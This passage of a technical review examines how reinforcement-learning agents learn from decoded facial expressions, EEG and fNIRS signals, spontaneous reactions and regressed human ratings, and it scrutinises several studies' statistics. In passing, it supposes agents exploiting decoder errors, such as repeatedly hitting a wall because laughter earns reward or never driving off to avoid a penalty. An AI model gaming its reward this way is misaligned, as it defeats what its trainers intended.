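The signal factor *J* can be calculated from the accuracies Li and colleagues report. In the last group, for example, *J* is 0.79 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.54. This calculation assumes that "accuracy on positive keypresses" means the share of actual positive keypresses that the decoder recognised, not the share of its "good" predictions that were correct. Positive and negative keypresses were about equally common, so overall accuracy isn't misleading here, as it would be if the trainer approved of nearly everything.

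If the errors were random, an agent would in theory need about $1/J^2$ times as much feedback as with a perfect decoder, which is ten times as much in the keys-only group and 3.4 times as much in the group with both changes. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Even if all 498 trainers used the full fifteen minutes, they pressed a key about once every two seconds on average. The clips for successive keypresses must therefore often overlap, and one misread expression can produce several wrong predictions in a row.

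### Replaying the recordings with four kinds of reward

To test whether these predictions were good enough to learn from, the researchers replayed the recorded training sessions. In a replay, a new agent goes through the states and actions of an old session, and the experimenter chooses the rewards. The agent updates its model at each step but doesn't choose the actions. After every 200 steps, up to 2,800, the researchers froze the agent's policy and let it play 20 games on its own. They used its score in those games to measure success.

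They compared four rewards:

- *Weighted keypresses* are the graded labels that the visitors' own agents had learned from, with each keypress divided among recent steps.
- *Binary keypresses* keep only whether the label is positive or negative. A binary decoder that never made a mistake would supply the same reward.
- *Predicted binary feedback* is the decoder's guess at the moments when the trainer had pressed a key.
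- *Random feedback* is positive or negative with equal probability.

In three of the four groups, agents trained on predicted feedback did only a little better than those trained on random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, they scored about 10, while agents trained on binary keypresses scored about 20. Li and colleagues call this "close" and conclude that learning from facial expressions alone is possible.

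Calling these scores "close" is generous. Agents trained on the predictions scored 10 points, compared with 20 for a perfect decoder. Finishing a level earns 100 points, so the gap is worth one extra finished level in every ten games. Measured from zero, the predictions achieved half of what was possible with binary rewards. Measured from −10, roughly the score when Mario dies at once, they achieved two thirds. Both 10 and 20 are far below the 120 points that one of the researchers' own agents had reached on the first level.

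A small share of agents can also change the average score a lot in this game, because the 100-point bonus separates agents that finish levels from those that don't. If about fifteen of the 154 agents in a group each finished one more level in every game, that would account for the whole gap. The researchers don't report a statistical test of the difference between the curves.

The results also do not establish that decoders become useful at an accuracy of 78%. *J* was only slightly higher in the group with both changes (0.54) than in the leaderboard group (0.45), and the theory predicts a gradual improvement. The two groups also contained different people and had different instructions. A cleaner test would use the recordings from the most successful group and add errors to the predictions until their accuracy fell to 73%. If the agents then did little better than with random feedback, accuracy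 would be the likely reason.

A binary predictor could do worse than random feedback, which Li and colleagues describe as the worst case, if its errors were systematic rather than random. For example, a decoder that consistently mistook concentration for disapproval would teach the agent to avoid the moves that the trainer was watching most closely.

### What is lost when feedback becomes binary

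With each of the four rewards, the score rose quickly and then fell. It recovered with weighted keypresses but not with binary ones. Li and colleagues infer that the weights helped the agents recover, and that a regression decoder might therefore do better than their classifier.

The inference about the weights is plausible because TAMER fits an average to the labels for similar situations, and removing the weights can change the sign of that average. Suppose the labels for running right at a certain spot are +1.5, +1.2, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. The large ones come from a trainer who pressed "good" several times in quick succession. The small ones are shares of a "bad" that mostly applied to a neighbouring step. The average is +0.4, so the agent prefers running right to an action with a predicted reward of 0. In binary form the labels are two +1s and three −1s, which average −0.2, so the agent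 stops running right. Every binary label in this example has the correct sign, so even a perfect binary decoder would make the agent worse.

The reason the score fell is less certain. Li and colleagues observed that trainers first taught Mario to run right, which finishes the level, and later tried to teach harder things such as picking up mushrooms, which earn no points. This meant making him stop or turn back, which would lower the score even if the agent was learning exactly what the trainer wanted. But the score also fell with random feedback, which contains no information about mushrooms, so some of the fall must have another cause, perhaps the states and actions in the later parts of the recordings.

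The case for regression has a larger gap, because the researchers never trained a regression decoder. They claim in the abstract and introduction that regression "would significantly improve the performance of agents", but in the results section they say only that it "might" help and call for further investigation. The cautious version is right, because the replay compared two versions of the real keypresses. It supports the claim that correct magnitudes are useful to the agent, but it doesn't show that a face reveals those magnitudes or that an agent would still benefit from noisy estimates of them.

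A face may not reveal these weights. Every keypress was worth +1 or −1, so the weights reflect how often the trainer pressed and how TAMER's credit rule divided each press among the recent steps, rather than grades of approval. A delighted trainer may well press three times and smile more broadly, and a regression decoder could learn that connection. But the division among steps depends on timing, which a smile reflects poorly if at all.

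The replay could have kept the weights without regression. The decoder had a clip for each keypress, and the time of each keypress was recorded, so the researchers could have replaced every +1 or −1 with the decoder's prediction and then applied the usual credit rule. This would have produced graded labels from a binary classifier. However, if the decoder misclassifies the face during three quick presses, the agent receives one large wrong label instead of one small one.

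A few more replays of the same recordings would settle most of this:

| Reward in the replay | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Decoder's guess for each keypress, divided by the credit rule | Whether weights still help when about a fifth of the signs are wrong |
| Real signs, with the weights shuffled among the steps | Whether the agents recover because the weights are informative or merely because they vary |
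| The classifier's probability of "good", without rounding | Whether giving doubtful clips less influence is enough |
| A regression decoder fitted to the weighted labels and tested on new people | Whether faces contain information about magnitude that an agent can use |

The regression decoder would have to beat both the rounded classifier and the unrounded one. If it beat only the rounded classifier, the benefit could come from expressing uncertainty, which a classifier can also do. The comparison should also use the same network and clips, since a stronger network would improve the results regardless of the loss function.

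Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) argue in *DQN-TAMER* that feedback should be binary because people find it difficult to give fine-grained scores. The Mario results don't contradict this, because nobody asked the museum visitors for a score. The magnitudes came from keys that the visitors could press as often as they liked.

### Limits of the replay

The recorded actions came from an agent that was learning from the real keypresses. An agent that learns from predictions will make different mistakes, and the recording contains no reactions to them. If a wrong prediction teaches the new agent to jump too early, a live trainer would see Mario fall into the pit and press "bad". In the replay, Mario still jumps as the original agent did, and the new agent's mistake shows up only in the test games. The replay may therefore underestimate what an agent could learn from a live trainer who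 corrects it.

A replay may also overestimate how well an agent would learn from predicted feedback. The old agent was trained on accurate feedback, so its recorded path probably goes through more useful situations than an agent misled by its decoder would reach. A replay also can't show whether an agent would exploit the decoder's errors. A live agent could run into a wall repeatedly because the trainer's laughter earns it reward, but in a replay the number of collisions is fixed. Without a live experiment, nobody can tell whether the replay overestimates or underestimates learning overall.

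The keypresses also marked when the trainer had made a judgement, so the decoder only had to classify it as positive or negative. Without keypresses, a decoder would also have to detect when the trainer was reacting to Mario, and it could mistake other expressions, such as a smile at someone in the room, for feedback. Suppose a trainer reacts to 100 steps out of 1,000, and the decoder wrongly detects a reaction in one tenth of the other 900. Even if it finds every real reaction, it will add 90 false ones, so almost half of the rewards will be unrelated to Mario's behaviour. The 78% accuracy at known moments is therefore an upper estimate of how accurate a similar decoder would be in continuous use.

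The predictions worked best for trainers who had been asked to make faces. Smiling on purpose while pressing "good" is a second way of giving direct feedback. It takes effort, and a main reason for reading faces was to save effort. The instruction may also have harmed training. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that it made training by female participants significantly worse, especially among girls under 13 and those whose agents did poorly. The researchers had expected the extra task to distract people but had not predicted this pattern, and subgroup results can easily arise by chance.

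The leaderboard had no such drawback. It improved the agents (p = 0.035), helped the best trainers most, and raised the decoder's accuracy more than the instruction did. But for trainers who had only the leaderboard and weren't asked for facial expressions, predicted feedback was still barely better than random.

### Face decoders since 2020

No one appears to have replicated the replay study. Recent research on faces has mostly tried to detect when a robot has made an error, without training an agent on the result. The decoder's task there is similar, and the results can be converted to *J*, which is twice the average of the two class accuracies, minus 1.

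Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, showed people in a laboratory 30 videos. A third showed robots failing, a third showed people failing, and the rest contained no failure. A webcam and a camera worn around the neck recorded the viewers' faces, and the data from 25 viewers were usable. For viewers who weren't in the training data, *J* was about 0.26 with standard facial measurements from the webcam and 0.33 with facial movements reconstructed from the neck camera. These values are close to the 0.31 for the museum visitors who only had the keys. Models that worked directly on the images had a *J* of about 0.

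Training on 5% of the test person's data raised accuracy from 61% to 79% with the webcam measurements and from 66% to 85% with the neck camera. This suggests that a short calibration session could help a face decoder more than a better network would. However, the researchers picked the 5% at random, so the training and test samples came from the same videos, sometimes probably only moments apart. The models may have partly learned how a person sat during a particular video. A fairer test would use different videos for calibration and testing.

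Conditions were closer to everyday use in the *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), a research competition that supplied webcam recordings people had made at home, with uncontrolled lighting and camera angles. One task was to tell from at most two seconds of a person's spontaneous reactions whether they were watching a failure. Tested on new people, the organisers' model had a *J* of about 0.01. Overall accuracy would hide this, because 87% of the test clips showed failures. In another task, viewers watched a scene that stopped before its outcome and said whether it would end well. Predicting their answers from their faces gave a *J* of 0.14.

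Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organisers' model on at least one task, so these figures are not the limit of the technology. They also don't prove that decoders have become worse since the museum study. The organisers had about 1,300 clips for training on the failure task, while Li and colleagues had over 200,000 keypresses. Each keypress also came from someone who had just formed a judgement, whereas a person watching a video may feel nothing in particular.

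The *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) combined facial features with head-pose and speech features from about 16 hours of conversation with a robot or a voice assistant. It counted 414 errors from the system's perspective but only 224 from the users' perspective. A decoder of human feedback should aim to detect the errors users perceive, because an error that doesn't bother them won't show on their faces.

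Faces have also been used to predict graded scores, though not for game agents. *FERGI* (Feng, Ma and de Sa, 2023) trained a network to score how pleasant people's facial reactions to computer-generated images were. Adding this score to existing models that rate an image from its content and the user's request improved their agreement with people's preferences. Faces can therefore add information that the thing being judged doesn't supply on its own, but the study doesn't show whether the size of the score would help an agent more than its sign.

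Some agents have learned from faces in real time. Arakawa and colleagues used a camera to give binary feedback to an agent in a maze, but the agent also received the maze's own reward, and the influence of the human feedback faded over time. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used live reactions to improve an agent's policy.

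## Experiments with brain signals and spontaneous reactions

In the Infinite Mario replay, the decoder's predictions were the agent's only reward. Most agents trained with brain signals also receive a task reward that is always correct, such as a bonus for reaching the goal, so their success is weaker evidence that the decoder works.

### Only reward or supplement

If a designer adds predicted feedback to a task reward with a weight *w*, the agent maximises

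$$V_{\text{task}}(\pi) + w\,\hat V(\pi)$$

Suppose policy A earns Δ more task reward than policy B, but the decoder's errors make B look better by ε. The agent still prefers A as long as Δ > *w*ε, where *w* is the weight on the decoder's feedback. Without a task reward, it prefers B no matter how small ε is. For example, if finishing a maze earns 10 more task reward than wandering, and the decoder's errors favor wandering by 6, the agent finishes the maze at *w* = 1 but wanders at *w* = 2.

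Even a poor decoder can usefully supplement a task reward. When the only reward comes at the goal, an agent may search for a long time before first reaching it, and even slightly informative feedback shortens the search. The task reward can then teach it the rest. Experiments that combine the two can show that the decoded signal speeds up learning, but not that an agent would learn the right behaviour from the signal alone, which is what matters when nobody knows how to write a task reward.

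### How a decoder detects an error-related potential

When a person notices a mistake, their own or a machine's, the voltage at the scalp briefly dips. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes this error-related potential as a general response that occurs whether the person sees, hears or feels the mistake. Most other potentials of this type respond to one kind of event, such as a grammatical oddity.

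The dip is easy to see in an average over many mistakes but hard to see after a single one. Suppose the dip measures 5 microvolts and the brain's other activity varies with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. In a single trial, the noise is twice as large as the dip, while averaging 100 trials reduces the noise to 1 microvolt. The decoder has to work with single trials because the agent needs a reward for each action. Badly placed electrodes and differences between people make decoding harder.

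Xu and colleagues removed frequencies below 0.5 and above 40 hertz, then took an 800-millisecond stretch of signal for each action. They combined the electrodes' signals using weights that make the typical response stand out from the noise. They described each stretch by how the combined channels varied together, and used a regression to turn this description into a score. They counted scores above a threshold as errors, and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the training data. That threshold does not always give the highest *J*.

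Twelve people watched an agent move through a maze. On average, the decoder recognised 73% of wrong moves and 70% of correct ones, so *J* was 0.43. The figures were 80% and 85% (*J* = 0.65) for the person with the clearest signals, and 60% and 56% (*J* = 0.16) for the person with the weakest. In theory, an agent would need about sixteen times as much feedback from the second of these people as from the first.

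The decoder's errors also depended on the move. It recognised 77% of the mistakes in which the agent moved to a wrong cell, but 72% of those in which the agent stayed where it was. Nine of the ten most reliably recognised mistakes were moves to a wrong cell. Because of this small systematic error, an agent would be punished slightly less often for bumping into walls than for wrong turns.

Training a decoder requires examples of actions known to be right or wrong, which may not exist for a task the agent has yet to solve. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether a decoder trained on one game works on another. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong move gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with 0.5 as chance. A decoder trained in the maze had an AUC of 0.89 there. One trained on a simple game of catching eggs scored 0.81 in the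 maze, and one trained on moving a cursor left or right scored 0.69. These tests did not examine whether a decoder trained on one person works on another.

### Faster learning in a maze

According to Xu and colleagues, earlier experiments had used error-related potentials as the only reward, but in tasks with very few states and only two actions. In their own maze, the agent also received a reward for winning.

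Their first method used the decoder at every step of training and added a penalty whenever it detected an error. Each run used about 2,070 evaluations, which would take 52 minutes at one action every 1.5 seconds. But each person's session with a game lasted less than fifteen minutes, and the published curves average ten runs. People can't have watched all these runs from start to finish, so the researchers must have reused recorded responses or simulated new ones.

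In their second method, people watched up to twenty complete games before the agent started training. Xu and colleagues then fitted a reward estimator to the decoder's output. They assumed that the observer has a value $Q_H(s,a)$ for each action and would choose actions with the probability

$$\pi_H(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_H(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_H(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

where α sets how random the choices are. The fit raises this probability for actions that produced no error-related potential and lowers it for actions that produced one. The fitted values supply an additional reward in every state, including states that nobody watched. After *e* episodes, this reward has a weight of $3e^{-e/80}$ (with the first *e* as Euler's number), which falls from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.07 after 300.

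With this method, the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as without feedback and used 76% fewer evaluations than with the first method. Xu and colleagues measured learning speed by counting the episodes until the agent had won 32 games in a row. Because the weight fades, errors in the estimator can slow learning but can't permanently prevent the agent from reaching the goal.

Xu and colleagues also compared the EEG decoder with keypresses. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, labelled a maze agent's moves. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, the more active workers correctly labelled 74% of its correct moves and 53% of its wrong ones. When it moved every half second, the figures fell to 56% and 22%. Xu and colleagues conclude that EEG is more accurate than manual labelling. The comparison is biased towards EEG, because unlabelled moves apparently counted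 as failures, and paid online workers may have been less attentive than volunteers in a laboratory. But it does show that keypresses work badly when the agent moves fast.

### A robot arm and twelve recorded observers

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* applies the idea to a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm has to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without touching four obstacles. A neural network decoder estimates the probability $p_t$ that an observer has just perceived an error, and the agent receives $1-p_t$ in addition to its task reward. For each of the twelve people, the researchers fitted a decoder on data from the other eleven, then trained five agents with different random seeds.

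The researchers compared the results with two task rewards. The sparse reward gives points only for success and penalises collisions, while the dense reward adds hand-designed points for following a good path. In the last third of training, agents with only the sparse reward never succeeded, those that also had the decoded signal succeeded 39% of the time, and those with the dense reward succeeded 54% of the time. The researchers call the last two results comparable, although they differ by 15 percentage points. Success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of about 40 points.

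Most decoders were between 70% and 90% accurate, and a few were barely better than chance. The study states that agents generally did better with more accurate decoders but gives no correlation coefficient. It puts more emphasis on the good results with weak decoders, and concludes that the method is robust to noise.

However, the EEG came from a public dataset of twelve people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, so nobody watched this arm. During training, the software fed these recordings to the decoder as if they were live reactions. The result therefore depends on how the software matched reactions to one robot's mistakes with the actions of another. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, a follow-up with the same dataset, describes playing the recordings one after another. Neither study describes a rule for selecting a recorded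 reaction to an error when the arm makes one.

If the researchers used such a rule, the rule already contained the correct evaluation. The experiment would then be a simulation in which a real decoder corrupts a known reward, and it would still provide evidence about noise. If the recordings ran in order, the decoded reward was unrelated to what the arm was doing, and *J* was 0. The improvement would then need another explanation, for example that random rewards made the arm explore more widely. The good results with weak decoders would fit this explanation, but also an agent that averages out noise. Training agents on the same recordings in shuffled order would show which explanation is right.

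The follow-up trained agents for longer, replaced the reward $1-p_t$ with $0.5-p_t$, and tried five weights for it:

| Weight of the decoded signal | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse task reward only) | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

At a weight of 0.5, the agents did worse than with no signal. According to the study, the high weight may have amplified the decoder's noise and made the arm too cautious. One would expect this once *w*ε exceeds Δ. But in the first study, where the researchers tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the highest gave the best returns. The best weight evidently depends on details such as the scale of the rewards, so a designer would have to find it by testing agents on a trusted reward.

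The follow-up also concludes that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but its figures don't support this. The agents collided more often at three of the five weights than with the sparse reward, and the standard deviations were several times larger than the means. The master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* reports the same experiment as the first study, with the same numbers, so it adds no independent evidence.

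### Predicting a driver's brain response from the road

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) needed no EEG while their agent trained. They recorded people's EEG in a virtual-reality driving simulator as the car in front braked without warning. They used data from 20 of the 32 participants and excluded the rest because of motion sickness or lack of engagement. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the car braked, the EEG showed a peak called the P3, which follows surprising events. The peak was higher when participants had to brake themselves than when the simulator braked for them.

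The researchers then trained a network to predict from images of the road whether the driver's response would be strong. Its predictions were right 82% of the time. This report calls such a network a reward estimator because its only input is the agent's situation. The driving agent received the predicted probability of a strong response as a penalty. It also received a task reward that penalised collisions and standing still and rewarded keeping a good distance.

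The P3 in this experiment indicates a demanding moment on the road, not a judgement of the agent's driving. So if the prediction were the only reward, the agent could avoid the penalty by staying away from other cars altogether, for example by never setting off. The task reward rules this out.

In the braking scenario, agents with the added penalty averaged a driving score of 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for the same algorithm without it. Three people also spent about ten hours comparing 2,000 pairs of video clips, and agents with a reward model fitted to their choices scored 66. Each figure is an average over five seeds. If the published spreads of 31 and 39 points are standard deviations across these runs, the 13-point lead over the model fitted to choices has a standard error of about 22, so it could easily be chance. The improvement over the plain algorithm is much clearer. In a second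 scenario, turning left across traffic, agents scored 57 with the penalty, 49 with the model fitted to choices, and 45 with neither. In that scenario, even the improvement over the plain algorithm is uncertain.

These experiments did not test whether the EEG was necessary. A penalty based on a simple measure of danger, such as the time left before a collision, might have worked just as well.

### Blood flow and graded labels

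Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses infrared light to measure blood flow in the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but blood flow lags behind events by five to seven seconds, so in a fast game the signal can't be traced to the action that caused it.

In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) used a headband to record blood flow in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, of 25 people. The participants either watched or controlled an agent in one of three tasks: moving a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft, or flying a bird between pipes. When they watched, the agent performed well until a random point, then began to choose bad actions. The researchers labelled the agent's performance in three ways: as good or bad, on a three-level scale, and as a continuous measure of how far its action was from the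 choices of ten near-optimal policies. They trained decoders to predict each kind of label but did not train an agent on the predictions.

They did not do so either in a longer follow-up, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, which gives separate results for people who were not in the training data. The table averages the follow-up's six conditions, each of which combines one task with either watching or controlling. The F1 score combines the share of cases a decoder finds with the share of its detections that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

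| Test data | F1, two levels | F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| People who were in the training data | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people, after calibration on 20% of their data | 0.55 | 0.41 |

For new people, the decoders were no better than guessing. Calibration helped, but if the two-level scores are close to the decoders' accuracy, an F1 of 0.55 corresponds to a *J* of about 0.1, and an agent would need roughly a hundred times as much feedback as with a perfect decoder. The first paper had reported higher scores for familiar people than the follow-up did, about 77% for two levels and 72% for three. The follow-up's scores may be lower partly because the researchers discarded surplus examples so that all levels were equally common. The first paper also tested decoders on tasks they had not been trained on, and most did poorly.

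The continuous labels make it possible to test a regression decoder, which the Mario study did not do. Regression explained about 80% of the variation in the agent's error for people in the training data, but it failed for new people. In the condition where calibration worked best, controlling the spacecraft, it explained 1% of the variation before calibration and 23% after training on 30% of the new person's data.

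The high figure for people whose data the decoder was trained on may be misleading. The decoder's input windows lasted five to seven seconds but started only one or two seconds apart, so the training and test data may have contained much of the same signal.

The labels also measured the agent's performance rather than the person's opinion of it. Participants may not have had much of an opinion, since they described watching the spacecraft and the bird as boring. When people controlled the agent themselves, changes in blood flow may have come from the effort of playing, which would be absent in someone who was only watching.

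### Reactions from people who are not teaching

An agent can also learn from the facial expressions of someone who isn't trying to teach it, if it can interpret them. In DQN-TAMER, Arakawa and colleagues used an existing program to recognise emotions from the face and decided in advance which emotions counted as good or bad feedback. Such a fixed rule can easily be wrong, because people also smile from amusement or frustration. The DQN-TAMER agent could tolerate these mistakes because it also received a task reward.

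In their EMPATHIC framework, Cui and colleagues learned from data what the reactions meant. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi earn 6 points for picking up a passenger, lose 1 for hitting a roadblock and lose 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care about each event. The researchers told participants only that they were recording participants' reactions for research, and didn't ask them to teach or make faces.

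Before training a model, six of the researchers tested whether people could read these reactions. They watched each observer's face alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object by value. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random guessing. The six averaged 0.21, so they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. One did worse than chance, and the best reached 0.57, or 78% of pairs. Only that best result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The faces therefore contained some information about the rewards, but most of the researchers could infer little from them.

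The researchers relied on smiles, pouts, raised or lowered eyebrows, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls, and designed the decoder to detect similar signs. Software measures facial muscle activity and head position in every video frame. The decoder also receives the frequencies of head movement, which distinguish nodding and shaking from slower changes of posture. A neural network estimates the probability of each possible reward from a short sequence of these measurements. It receives no information about the game, so the same decoder can be used for other tasks.

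The agent uses these probabilities to update its beliefs about which reward function is the true one. Suppose it knows that the three objects are worth 6, −1 and −5, but not which is which. There are six possible assignments, so the probability that a passenger is worth 6 starts at one third. The taxi picks up a passenger, and from the observer's face the decoder assigns a probability of 0.5 to a reward of 6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to −5. The agent's belief that passengers are worth 6 rises to 50%, and after three such reactions, if they are independent, it rises to

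$$\frac{0.5^3}{0.5^3 + 0.3^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 78\%$$

In this setting, an agent can learn from a weak decoder without a task reward, because each reaction helps it choose between a few possibilities. An agent that had to learn a separate value for each situation would need far more reactions, but its designer would have to know much less about the task in advance.

Cui and colleagues report that the trained decoder could use recorded reactions to rank events and that an agent improved its policy using live reactions, in what they call an initial evaluation. They also used the decoder to rank a robot's attempts at sorting cans into a recycling bin, based on the reactions of people watching. They present this as a proof of concept for transferring a decoder between tasks.

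## When regression on human ratings beats the raw ratings

Star ratings need no decoder, but they are still a noisy reward because people disagree with one another and often rate the same behaviour differently the second time. A designer can give the agent these ratings directly, or fit a regression to them and use its predictions as the reward. An agent can sometimes learn more from the predictions than from the ratings themselves, even though the regression only approximates what people would say.

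### What regression can add

Regression can average out noise across similar cases. Suppose people rate translations from 1 to 5, and each rating differs from the translation's true quality by a random error with a standard deviation σ of one star. A crude regression puts *k* similar translations in a group and predicts the group's average rating for all of them. If each translation has *m* ratings, the expected squared errors are

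$$\text{raw average: } \frac{\sigma^2}{m}, \qquad \text{regression: } \frac{\sigma^2}{km} + b^2$$

where *b* is the typical gap between a translation's quality and the average quality of its group. This is the bias that comes from treating similar cases as equal. With ten translations in a group and a gap of half a star, the errors are:

| Ratings per translation | Raw average | Regression |
|---|---|---|
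| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 |

The break-even point is $m = \sigma^2(1-1/k)/b^2$, which is 3.6 here, so regression beats the raw average only when each translation has three or fewer ratings. Noisier raters raise the break-even point, and larger differences in quality between similar-looking translations lower it. A flexible network can reduce *b* by distinguishing more cases, but then each prediction depends on fewer ratings.

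Bias is the more serious of the two errors for an agent, because it doesn't average out when the agent repeats a behaviour. Regression also can't remove errors that raters share, such as overrating fluent translations that leave something out.

Regression can also preserve how high or low a rating is. Suppose a daring policy earns a rating of 10 half the time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 7, while a safe policy always earns 6. If the system converts ratings above 5 to "good" and the rest to "bad", the safe policy is always good and the daring one only half the time, so the agent learns the safe policy despite its lower average. The proposal to replace the Mario face classifier with a regression depends on this argument, though nobody has tested it on faces.

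Finally, regression can estimate rewards for outputs that nobody rated. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens, there are $30{,}000^{100}$ possible translations of a sentence, as Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, and a user rates at most the one they are shown. The regression's scores for the others become less reliable the more a translation differs from the rated ones.

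### Replacing a noisy reward with its estimate

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) tested the averaging effect without human raters in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Many algorithms keep an estimate *V(s)* of each state's long-run value and, after every step, move it towards a target, $r + \gamma V(s')$. Romoff and colleagues replaced the observed reward *r* in the target with a prediction from a network they fitted to the agent's observed rewards by regression.

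If the prediction is the average of *N* independent rewards for the same situation, its variance is 1/*N* of the variance of a single reward. The variance of the whole target then changes by

$$-\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\Big[\operatorname{var}(r) + 2\operatorname{cov}\big(r,\gamma V(s')\big)\Big]$$

Averaging rewards lowers the variance of the target unless high rewards strongly tend to precede states of low value. For example, if the reward has a variance of 1 and the value of the next state independently adds 0.2, averaging 20 rewards lowers the variance from 1.2 to 0.25.

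The usual updates already average out some noise, because each one moves the estimate only a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way to the target. In a one-step task with a constant α, the estimate retains α/(2 − α) of the reward's variance, or 5% at α = 0.1 and 33% at α = 0.5. A predicted reward should therefore help most when α is large. In a small task with five states in a row and rewards that appeared only half the time, the predicted reward kept the values accurate at high learning rates.

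Romoff and colleagues then trained four simulated robots for a million steps with three kinds of corrupted reward. The table gives the average gain from using predictions, as a percentage of the better baseline's lead over a random policy.

| Corruption of the reward | Level | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −8% |
| Added normal noise | standard deviation 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 29%, 74%, 90%, 176% |
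| Replacement by a random number from −1 to 1 | probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 84%, 98%, 184%, 557% |
| Replacement by zero | probability 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 0%, −5%, 4%, 59%, 105% |

The 8% loss with a clean reward comes from approximation error, since there is no noise to remove. Six Atari games showed a similar loss of 9% with a clean reward, and gains of 13% to 685% with normal noise. The largest percentages are misleading because when the baseline barely beats a random policy, even a small improvement is a large percentage gain. The 557% average across the four robots comes mostly from HalfCheetah, which gained 2,044%. The other three averaged a 62% gain, which is still substantial.

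One of the two baselines also learned to predict the reward, but only as an extra training task for its value network. The agents with predicted rewards usually beat it, so the gain came from using the predictions as the reward, not just from learning to predict it.

Replacing rewards with zero is the most relevant case for human feedback, because it resembles a trainer who often doesn't respond. The predictions made little difference on average when 60% to 80% of rewards were replaced. They clearly helped when 90% or more were replaced, though at 90% two of the four robots still did worse with them. Romoff and colleagues suspect the network had trouble learning from data in which nearly every reward was zero.

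The choice of inputs also affects the bias. Some of the robot tasks penalise large motor forces. An estimator that receives only the state predicts the same average penalty for gentle and violent actions, so its reward no longer discourages violent ones. But in the Atari games the state was usually enough, and adding the action would have made the reward harder to estimate.

All three corruptions leave the average reward unchanged or multiply it by a positive constant, so they don't change which policy is best in these tasks. The experiment shows that estimation can speed up learning when ratings contain random errors. It doesn't test whether estimation can correct ratings that favour the wrong behaviour.

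### Correcting predictions with real ratings

A designer can use both predictions and ratings. The *doubly robust estimator* uses predictions for everything the new policy might do, then corrects them with the ratings people gave.

Suppose that a company has a log of *n* outputs with one rating each. An existing system produced output $y_i$ for input $x_i$ with the known probability $\mu(y_i\mid x_i)$, and a user rated it $r_i$. To estimate how users would rate a new policy π, the company calculates

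$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y) + \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The inner sum is the average predicted rating under the new policy. The other term adds the prediction error on the logged output, with more weight when the new policy is more likely than the old system to produce that output.

As an invented example, take one sentence with two possible translations. The old system chose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Users would rate A at 0.6 and B at 0.8, but the regression predicts only 0.5 for B. The new policy always chooses B, so its true value is 0.8. Each log entry contributes the following to the estimate:

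| Method | Entry shows A | Entry shows B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reweighted ratings only | 0 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Doubly robust | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.3 / 0.2 = 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Predictions alone give a precise but wrong answer. Reweighted ratings give the right answer on average, but they are so noisy that the company would need about seven times as many entries to be as certain as with the doubly robust estimate. That estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities μ are right.

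This protection works only if the old system varied the outputs it showed. A commercial translation service normally shows only its most likely output, to avoid giving users worse ones, and the log then contains no ratings of B. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence describe a version for such logs that corrects the prediction only for the output that was shown. For every other output, the agent relies on the regression alone, and it cannot learn from the log that B deserves 0.8.

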